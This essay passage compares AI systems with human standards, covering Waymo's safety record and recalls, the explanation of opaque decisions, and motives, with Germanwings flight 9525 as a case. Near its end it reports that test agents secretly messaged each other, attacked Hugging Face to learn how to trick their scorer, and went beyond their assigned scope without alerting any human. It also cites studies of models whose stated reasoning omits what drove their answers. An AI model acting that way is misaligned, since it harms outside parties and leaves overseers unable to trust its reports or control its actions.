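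The evidence about cyclists is less consistent. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist. In the IIHS study, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's result for serious injuries and deaths is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

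In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none over that distance, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit on their rate of one every 90 million miles, half the human rate.

Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where a passing driver struck the rider and drove away. The Waymo seems not to have been at fault, but the figure for human drivers also includes drivers who weren't at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this crash.

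With one fatal crash, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is one per 57 million miles, a little below the human rate. A second fatal crash over the same distance would change the conclusion by raising the bound to one per 43 million miles, slightly above the human rate. The conclusion also depends on the benchmark. At Vance's national average of one death per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not be enough to show an improvement.

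This will change fairly soon. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach a billion miles in under four years. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo had 11, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Until then, Waymo also relies on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself, and reconstructed crashes can't reveal new kinds of accident that the software might cause.

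### Average drivers and attentive ones

All these benchmarks include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. One of Vance's readers argued that a driverless car should instead have to match a well-rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the average matters more, because replacing every driver with a robot that was better than the average driver would save lives. The same reader added that driverless cars don't replace all drivers at once. A robotaxi may replace a taxi driver, who is probably sober, or it may be cheap enough to attract someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk.

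Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars with either the average driver or an attentive one. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid. The attentive driver is closer to the standard used by Salay and Czarnecki, who took the perception of a mature, unimpaired person as good enough for driving.

Nobody can calculate an exact crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive. Going by the IIHS ratio, they would need to crash at less than a third of the average rate to match Waymo. That is demanding, because careful people still get hit by careless ones. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and an attentive human driver couldn't have avoided all of those 54 either.

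Waymo's cars are also better equipped than most, but this does not seem to be the main reason they have fewer injury claims. Critics quoted by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If they were right, Waymo's advantage should be much smaller when its cars are compared with other newer cars. But a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's involvement in the study is a reason for caution.

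### Roads, empty cars and missing mileage

The results apply to the places where Waymo has driven. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the miles driven at each speed limit, so this doesn't prove that Waymo had easier roads. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, but in May 2026 it paused that service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

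Many of Waymo's cars drive without passengers, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better, because there are fewer people in the cars to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. Waymo reasonably replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car has passengers, fell by the same 82%.

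Empty miles also add traffic. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If the same had been true in the IIHS study, Waymo would have had about 2.6 crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, which is 37% below the human rate per mile rather than 68% below. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxis also drive empty between fares, but it is relevant when a robotaxi replaces someone's own car.

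We also don't know whether other companies' cars are as safe. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, and 10 involving cars from Amazon-owned Zoox, but they couldn't calculate crash rates because they didn't know how far the cars had driven. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. A company with a good record has more reason to publish it than one with a bad record, so Waymo may not be typical.

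### People and engineering behind the record

Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations. The worker gives the car information about its surroundings, and Waymo says the car still does the driving. The accident record therefore reflects the safety of the cars and their support staff together. The accident rate might rise if help became scarce, for instance if a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and hundreds of cars requested help at once.

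The record also reflects a whole system rather than a neural network alone. As Vance noted, self-driving systems combine several models within a larger framework. Waymo says it tests every new version's hardware, driving behaviour and operations against set criteria, and makes a safety case before releasing it. This is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal, in which engineers surround a network with other safeguards, than to Roboff's idea of giving the network a check ride. The record is strong evidence that a system with learned parts can do a safety-critical job well, but it doesn't show how much those parts contributed or how they would perform alone.

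Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because each version alone would have too few for a precise result. Combining them makes sense for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but a good average over past versions can't show that the newest one has no serious fault.

### Faults shared by a whole fleet

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars running software released on 20 August 2025 sometimes stopped for the bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

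The cause was a feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from blocking buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, an article on a car complaints website, quotes the company's explanation that a car waiting for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. On this account, the cars detected the bus but gave priority to the wrong rule, so the fault did not lie in opaque perception and could also have occurred in conventional software.

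Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025, though it had already updated their software by 17 November. By then the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta had recorded another six.

The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin district complained that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, and similar ones. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into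 whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it had no reports of these cars hitting anyone. The violations would therefore not have appeared in the crash rates, although driving past a stopped school bus is plainly dangerous. This supports Philip Koopman's argument, reported by Infobae, that dashboards of combined safety figures can act as public relations material that plays down unusual cases.

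A second fault involved floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, then drove into the water. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because the software could make any of them do the same. The regulator estimated that all of the recalled cars had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather and changed their maps the same day, but was still working on a full repair in May. In 2025 it had recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

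People also drive into floods and past stopped school buses, but they don't all start making the same mistake overnight, as driverless cars can after a software update. On the other hand, Waymo tried to correct thousands of cars in a day after the flood, which nobody could do with human drivers.

The confidence interval for Waymo's 64 crashes assumes that they happened independently. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes on separate days, but the interval doesn't account for a shared fault whose trigger the fleet hasn't met yet. Suppose a storm or a faulty update led one in a hundred of the 3,791 cars to injure someone on the same day. That would be a disaster for the city where it happened, but the 38 or so extra injury crashes, added to the 182 in Waymo's data, would raise its rate only from 0.67 to 0.81 per million miles. The company's human benchmark is 3.77, and more than a fifth of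 the fleet would have to injure someone to reach it.

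## Opaque decisions: are machines held to a higher standard than people?

After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company traced the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking the buses. Engineers often can't explain a trained network's decision this way, and many people think networks are therefore unfit to make important decisions about people's lives. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, so demanding full explanations only from machines is a double standard.

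Suppose a hospital refuses a patient a kidney transplant. A surgeon who made that decision might say that the patient's heart is too weak for the operation. If a network trained on earlier transplants made it, the hospital might say that the network put the patient's chance of living another five years at 55%, below the required 60%. The surgeon's answer sounds much more like an explanation.

### Reasons and processes

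According to Zerilli and colleagues, the surgeon has given a reason for the decision but hasn't described the process that produced it. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. From the physical stance, we would describe the matter the surgeon is made of, and from the design stance, how the parts of the surgeon's brain work together. From the intentional stance, we refer only to beliefs and desires, such as the surgeon's belief that the patient's heart was weak and desire to avoid a death on the operating table.

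Patients, courts and colleagues accept intentional explanations, and nobody has ever required a surgeon to supply one of the other kinds. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want developers to explain networks in a similar way. They borrow four styles of explanation from a study that used car insurance as its example. For the transplant, these would be:

- how much each fact about the patient counted for or against the transplant
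- how often the network accepted patients of the same age or with the same illness
- a similar patient from the past, and what happened to them
- what would have had to be different, such as a heart that pumps out 45% of its blood with each beat instead of 35%.

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It also wanted regulators in fields such as medicine to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this would exclude neural networks for lacking transparency that doctors also lack.

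They don't oppose a legal right to an explanation. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whoever makes the decision, and they would accept a stricter standard for machines that became far more accurate and less biased than people.

### How well people know their own reasons

Much of the psychological evidence goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to explain choices whose causes the researchers had partly controlled. In one study, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

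In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled how often students gave the associated answer, here the brand Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

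These explanations may often have been partly true. Since 10% of students gave the expected answer without any cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the cue may have been only one of several causes, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study, because they haven't identified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

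Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) solved this problem with a conjuring trick. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

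People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, or 26% on a generous count that includes later reports. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as confident and detailed as those for their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed people hadn't noticed the swaps and weren't just afraid to speak up.

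The swaps prove that people can sincerely give a false reason. The same people's reasons for their real choices may still have been true, although Johansson and colleagues found the two kinds of explanation very hard to tell apart. A surgeon's decision also differs from choosing a face because it has consequences and a colleague can check the test results. But professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that found prejudicial news reports affect judges about as much as jurors, even when both try hard to be impartial.

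### The illusion of understanding

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that opaque human decisions worry us less than opaque algorithmic ones because we wrongly believe we understand them. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated how well they understood a decision by a person or by an algorithm, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain in detail how the person or algorithm made the decision.

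| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an offender will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a job applicant's video | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing joint disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants initially thought they understood the radiologist, for example, much better than the algorithm. Having to explain the diagnosis removed most of the difference.

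Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because we imagine how we would make the decision ourselves and assume that other people do the same. In another experiment, participants' confidence in their own ability to judge an offender correlated strongly with how well they thought they understood a judge (0.76), but less with how well they thought they understood an algorithm (0.48). When the researchers told participants that such judgements are very difficult for ordinary people, their illusion of understanding the judge shrank. Their illusion of understanding a radiologist also shrank when they first had to describe how they differed from a radiologist.

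These experiments measured how well people thought they understood a decision, but not whether they could predict it. Someone may have no idea how a surgeon weighs the evidence and still correctly expect the surgeon to refuse to operate on a patient whose heart is failing. Imagining what we would do is often a reasonable way to predict other people, because they resemble us. A driving examiner can rely on a short test for roughly the same reason. So the participants may have overestimated how well they could explain human decisions, but been right that they could predict them better than machine decisions.

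### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

Unlike the imaginary transplant network, a large language model can answer in fluent sentences when asked for its reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compares one such answer with what happened inside the network. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

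The model had probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and had separately learned to add. Ordinary training does little to make its explanations match how it adds. People who add quickly in their heads may also describe the school method, but most can switch to it if a teacher wants to see each step.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but this text, like an explanation given afterwards, can omit what influenced the answer. Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that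 omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity wasn't the cause.

In the transplant case, the hint might be a referring doctor's remark that the patient is unreliable. A model could refuse the transplant because of that remark but explain the refusal with a page about the patient's heart.

Lindsey also ran an experiment similar to the one with swapped photographs in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to use that word. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also planted the network's internal pattern for that word in its earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. In another experiment, he planted such patterns and asked models if they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models,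 correctly identified the planted idea about 20% of the time.

This 20% should not be compared with the 13% of swaps that people noticed, because the tasks are so different. Companies have also released newer models since. But the studies support Zerilli and colleagues' view that people and machines can both give plausible, false accounts of their decisions. They are also a reason not to rely on a language model's own account as the explanation Zerilli and colleagues want.

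### Arguments for a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for asking more of machines. The first uses the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the aircraft's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the system relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Only a design explanation shows how to prevent another crash.

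They accept that design explanations can matter for people too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we know far less about the brain's design than about an algorithm's, and we can't change it as easily. They argue that because we choose how algorithms work, we are more responsible for what they do, and should normally hold algorithms to a higher standard.

The Boeing system was conventional software, so engineers could read its design. A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 is closer to the transplant. In the 1990s, researchers tested several ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model with readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It had learned this because hospitals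 sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did unusually well. The researchers couldn't tell what similar patterns the neural network might have learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the error, because the pattern was real there. The error would have become dangerous only when doctors used the predictions to send people with asthma home. This is a good reason to want to know what a network relies on. It doesn't quite refute Zerilli and colleagues, though, because an accurate list of how each fact affected the prediction would also have revealed the problem.

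Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that such a list may not be available. Suppose a network reads a scan as 1,200 numbers and its decision depends on a combination of them such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

Nobody can translate this into a belief about the patient's heart. Other software can approximate it in ordinary words, but we can't check that the approximation is faithful if we don't know what the original means. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such networks we have to fall back on design explanations.

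This would be little help to the patient, who could be given a completely accurate formula and still not know why they can't have a kidney. Zerilli and colleagues could also answer that an experienced radiologist sometimes senses that a scan looks wrong without being able to say why.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI systems, but denies that this settles whether machines should be held to a higher standard. He argues that human opacity is stable, much the same in everyone, and comparatively safe, while AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A surgeon might be unconsciously biased against a patient who looks neglected, but hospitals know about that bias and can watch for it. A network might rate patients lower because of the type of scanner their local clinic uses, which nobody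 would think to check. Hill concedes that the difference would disappear for a kind of AI that we had observed for a long time and found as predictable as people. His argument therefore supports a higher standard for new networks, because we lack long experience with comparable systems, but not a permanent one for all machines.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others have duties of consideration towards them, and that using an opaque system can violate those duties. If the patient's heart has improved since the last scan, the hospital should take that into account, but a surgeon who simply follows the network's score may not know whether the score reflects the improvement. The network's average accuracy doesn't show that the hospital properly considered this patient's case.

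Overworked surgeons sometimes fail in this duty too, and we then say they have wronged the patient, so the duty holds people and machines to the same standard. But a surgeon can usually find out what a colleague considered by asking and checking the file, while asking a network may produce an account like Claude's description of addition. I think this is the best argument for the patient, because it shows why someone may need an explanation even from a system that is right more often than a surgeon.

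Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may harm society. If surgeons wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 suitable patients and a network wrongly refuses 80, banning the network denies 20 more of them a transplant. A comment on the study published by the British Psychological Society rightly stresses the words "more accurate", which has to be proved for each use. The pneumonia network also looked more accurate, but that was measured on patients whose treatment it hadn't yet changed.

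### Rerunning a network, questioning a surgeon

The hospital can test a network in ways it can't test a surgeon. It can run the same patient through the network again, changing only the number of missed appointments. If the estimate rises from 55% to 63%, the missed appointments made the difference, whatever explanation anyone has offered. A surgeon who has already seen the patient can't forget them and decide again. Researchers can compare many surgeons' answers to invented cases, but, like the stocking study, this shows a tendency in the group, not why one surgeon refused one patient.

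The new estimate may be unreliable, because patients who miss no appointments usually differ in other ways too, so the altered file may be unlike any in the training data. Looking inside the network is even harder. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method for doing this gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Developers may also refuse access to their algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues describe Eric Loomis, an American whose six-year sentence was based partly on an algorithm's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the company kept the algorithm secret, but he lost, so it remained as opaque to him as a judge's brain even though the company could easily inspect it.

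A surgeon, on the other hand, can listen to an objection. If a patient explains that they missed appointments because the hospital's transport didn't arrive, the surgeon can see that this doesn't make the patient unreliable, change the decision, and remember to ask the next patient about transport. A network that receives only the number of missed appointments can't take the explanation into account. A language model could, but with fixed weights it would treat the next patient as if the conversation had never happened. But once developers identify the problem, they can correct every copy of the network, as Waymo tried to do after one of its cars drove into a flood.

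Giving a reason also commits the surgeon to some extent, because the next patient with the same heart condition can expect the same answer. Even a mistaken reason can have this effect. In a later experiment with swapped photographs, people who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they wrongly believed they had chosen before. This makes people more predictable, though it doesn't make their original explanation true.

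People can also lose their jobs or go to prison for a bad decision. Zerilli and colleagues don't think this justifies a stricter standard of transparency for machines. They argue that we threaten people with punishment because people may be lazy, greedy or spiteful, and that a machine without such motives doesn't need the threat. That is a fair answer if responsibility serves only to deter, but the patient also needs someone who must answer the complaint, correct the decision and pay for any harm. The hospital and the developer can do this for a network, as long as the law makes clear which of them has to.

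European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but Internet Policy Review's *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* points out that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A hospital might try to avoid this right by having a surgeon sign each refusal. That may not work, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Even if signing makes the surgeon legally responsible, it doesn't help the patient find out whether the refusal was a mistake unless the surgeon knows what the patient's score was based on.

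## Motives: a pilot who meant harm and AI agents that acted together

Patients rarely suspect a surgeon of wanting to harm them, even if they doubt the surgeon's explanation. We also assume that drivers and pilots mean no harm, and no examination tests this directly. An inspector would therefore want to know whether training gives a network decent motives as reliably as growing up gives them to people.

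### Human development as evidence

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), argued that their field had neglected people, its best evidence on this question. Many researchers started from mathematical models of ideal agents. One standard puzzle was how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which they chose because chemistry defines it exactly. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already value diamonds. The process that led them to do so has an explanation, whereas the puzzle may have no neat solution.

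They imagined an alien who says that its people solved alignment long ago by training computers made of protein. The training perhaps used little more than crude rewards, such as a signal for certain foods, and some of the computers ended up with values like ours. The alien has forgotten the details but leaves behind a few billion of the computers, which are human beings. Alignment researchers would surely study them before anything else.

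The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people come to care about some other people, and many also care about strangers or animals.
2. Genes can't contain a description of anyone's particular friends or children. They can build fairly simple reward signals and a brain that learns.
3. So learning within a lifetime must turn those signals into care for particular people.
4. The first machines with general intelligence will probably acquire their values in a way closer to ours than to an ideal agent's.
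5. Finding out how human learning produces care should therefore help engineers train machines that care about people.

Turner and Pope wanted to understand the mechanism well enough for engineers to choose what a machine would value. They didn't claim that machines will turn out well because most people do.

The fourth step requires that people and machines compute in similar ways, or at least learn values by similar processes. Learning from examples is not enough, since a spam filter does that too and nobody expects it to care about its users. Supporters of the argument compare it to flight, where the same aerodynamic laws apply to birds, which cannot lift a ton, and to aircraft that lift hundreds. The step could be true, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has found equivalent laws for how learning produces values. It is also unclear whether brains use anything like backpropagation,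 and language models need far more text than children do.

### Instinct, upbringing and power

Critics replied that evolution gave mammals parental instincts, and that care for strangers or animals may extend those instincts, whereas networks usually start with random weights. Turner and Pope's side answered that evolution explains why the mechanism behind human care exists but not how it works, and that the Wright brothers didn't have to breed birds to build an aeroplane. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from people. But if care depends on inborn reward signals, engineers will have to build something equivalent, and the human case gives little reason to expect care from networks trained without such signals.

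People also spend decades caring for others, being cared for and being judged on how they behave, whereas a language model mostly learns about these things from text. One reply is that children help others long before they have had much upbringing. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 22 of 24 children aged 18 months helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, for example by handing back a clothes peg the adult had dropped. But the earlier children start to help, the more likely the tendency is to be partly inborn, so this reply strengthens the objection about instinct.

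Power may also matter. Most people live among others who are about as strong as they are and can retaliate, and our treatment of farm animals suggests that we behave worse towards creatures that can't. Defenders of the argument point out that parents have great power over small children and usually love them, but parental love is probably the most instinctive kind of care. They also point to people who give up meat for the sake of animals, but most people still eat it.

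Some people develop little care for others. Psychopaths, about 1% of adults by common estimates, grow up in the same societies as everyone else. Supporters of Turner and Pope treat this variation as useful, because comparing people who care a great deal with people who don't could reveal what makes the difference. They add that finding the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so it may be possible to strengthen the mechanism much further. That may be true, but the variation among people doesn't show how much further. Unlike a researcher, an inspector has to decide about a particular candidate, who may be one of the exceptions.

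### Germanwings flight 9525

A pilot alone in a cockpit has almost complete power over everyone on board, and pilots are in this position every day without abusing it. An exception was Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. He waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on the Airbus A320 died.

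France's air accident investigators, the BEA, summarise Lubitz's medical history in *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*. From April 2008 he held the medical certificate that airline pilots need, and doctors renewed it every year. He had severe depression from August 2008 to July 2009. After that, his certificate included a waiver that let him fly but would become invalid if the depression came back.

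It probably came back in December 2014, when he began to show symptoms that could fit a psychotic depressive episode. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that a private doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. According to CBS News' *Report on crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 released*, Lubitz consulted dozens of doctors in his last weeks, and none of them told the authorities. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* attributes this to unclear rules on medical confidentiality and to Lubitz withholding information because he feared losing his licence.

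Lubitz's flying checks couldn't have revealed any of this, because they measure what a pilot can do, and he could fly well. The medical examination was the only check that might have caught him, but it depended heavily on what he chose to say. AVweb's *Germanwings Report* adds that no psychologist or psychiatrist took part in the renewals from 2010 to 2014, and that the waiver didn't require any specific assessment.

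A stricter psychiatric examination would have to find very few dangerous pilots among very many harmless ones. Suppose three of the world's 300,000 airline pilots would crash on purpose, and a test detects 90% of such people while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag two or three dangerous pilots and about 3,000 harmless ones. Airlines would have to ground around 1,100 harmless pilots for each dangerous one, and every pilot would have more reason to hide a depression that treatment could have cured.

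### Changes to the rules, and how rare such acts are

The investigators made 11 safety recommendations. They wanted clear rules on when a doctor must warn the authorities about a pilot, and airline support groups where pilots could discuss their problems with colleagues in confidence. No test can reliably detect a bad motive, but such groups give pilots less reason to hide an illness.

European law adopted part of this. Since 2021, airlines have had to arrange psychological assessments for pilots before they start flying passengers, and pilots must have access to a support programme. Authorities also carry out random alcohol tests. Medical confidentiality rules still differ between countries.

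Reinforced cockpit doors had become standard after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but on this flight the door prevented the captain from entering. Within days of the crash, EASA also recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed that advice in 2016, and German airlines dropped the practice the following year.

Such crashes are extremely rare. From 1994 to 2015, pilots probably crashed five passenger airliners on purpose, though investigators disagreed about two of them. This count excludes unexplained losses such as Malaysia Airlines flight 370. Airlines made very roughly 550 million flights in that time, or about one deliberate crash per 110 million flights. At that rate, deliberate crashes would account for about a twelfth of the overall risk of dying on a flight in 2022.

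We therefore trust pilots' motives, as we trust their skill, because of the record of earlier pilots. That record makes it reasonable for passengers to fly despite Lubitz. A new kind of machine has no such record for its skill or its motives.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other.

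METR, which evaluates AI models, describes what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the transcripts of their work. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers gained access to its servers and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

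OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them found the message board. The 700 that attacked the company were therefore at most a few per cent of the total, and 700 in 1,200 isn't the rate at which such agents attack companies in general. Some of the other 500 had stopped running before the attack began, so not all of them refused. Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined. That figure describes what the agents did once they were stuck, in contact with each other and running without the usual safeguards. It doesn't measure how often agents get into that position.

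### Why the agents joined

Many of the agents were working on tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the specified flaw. But some had read the paper that describes the test, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked so that the agents could trick it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the codes they already had.

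METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scorer or information about it. This seemed to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work seemed to be the main motive for another 30%. Twenty-one mentioned helping their fellow agents. These figures are rough, because a language model did the sorting and METR had no time to check it carefully. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed. But here the agents' actions fit their written reasons, since many had spent days trying to fool the scorer before the attack began.

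Many agents also wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it should continue even though the attack was "outside intended scope", because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI describes another that hesitated over unauthorised harm, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

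Lubitz meant to kill people. METR reports nothing comparable among the agents, whose written aims mostly concerned their test scores. They would therefore probably have passed a screening for hostility. People can also do serious harm without hostility. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The engineers presumably did not intend to harm anyone's health. They were trying to pass a test, and their colleagues were helping them cheat. The deception lasted for years, until outside researchers measured the exhaust on real roads.

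### Common-cause failure

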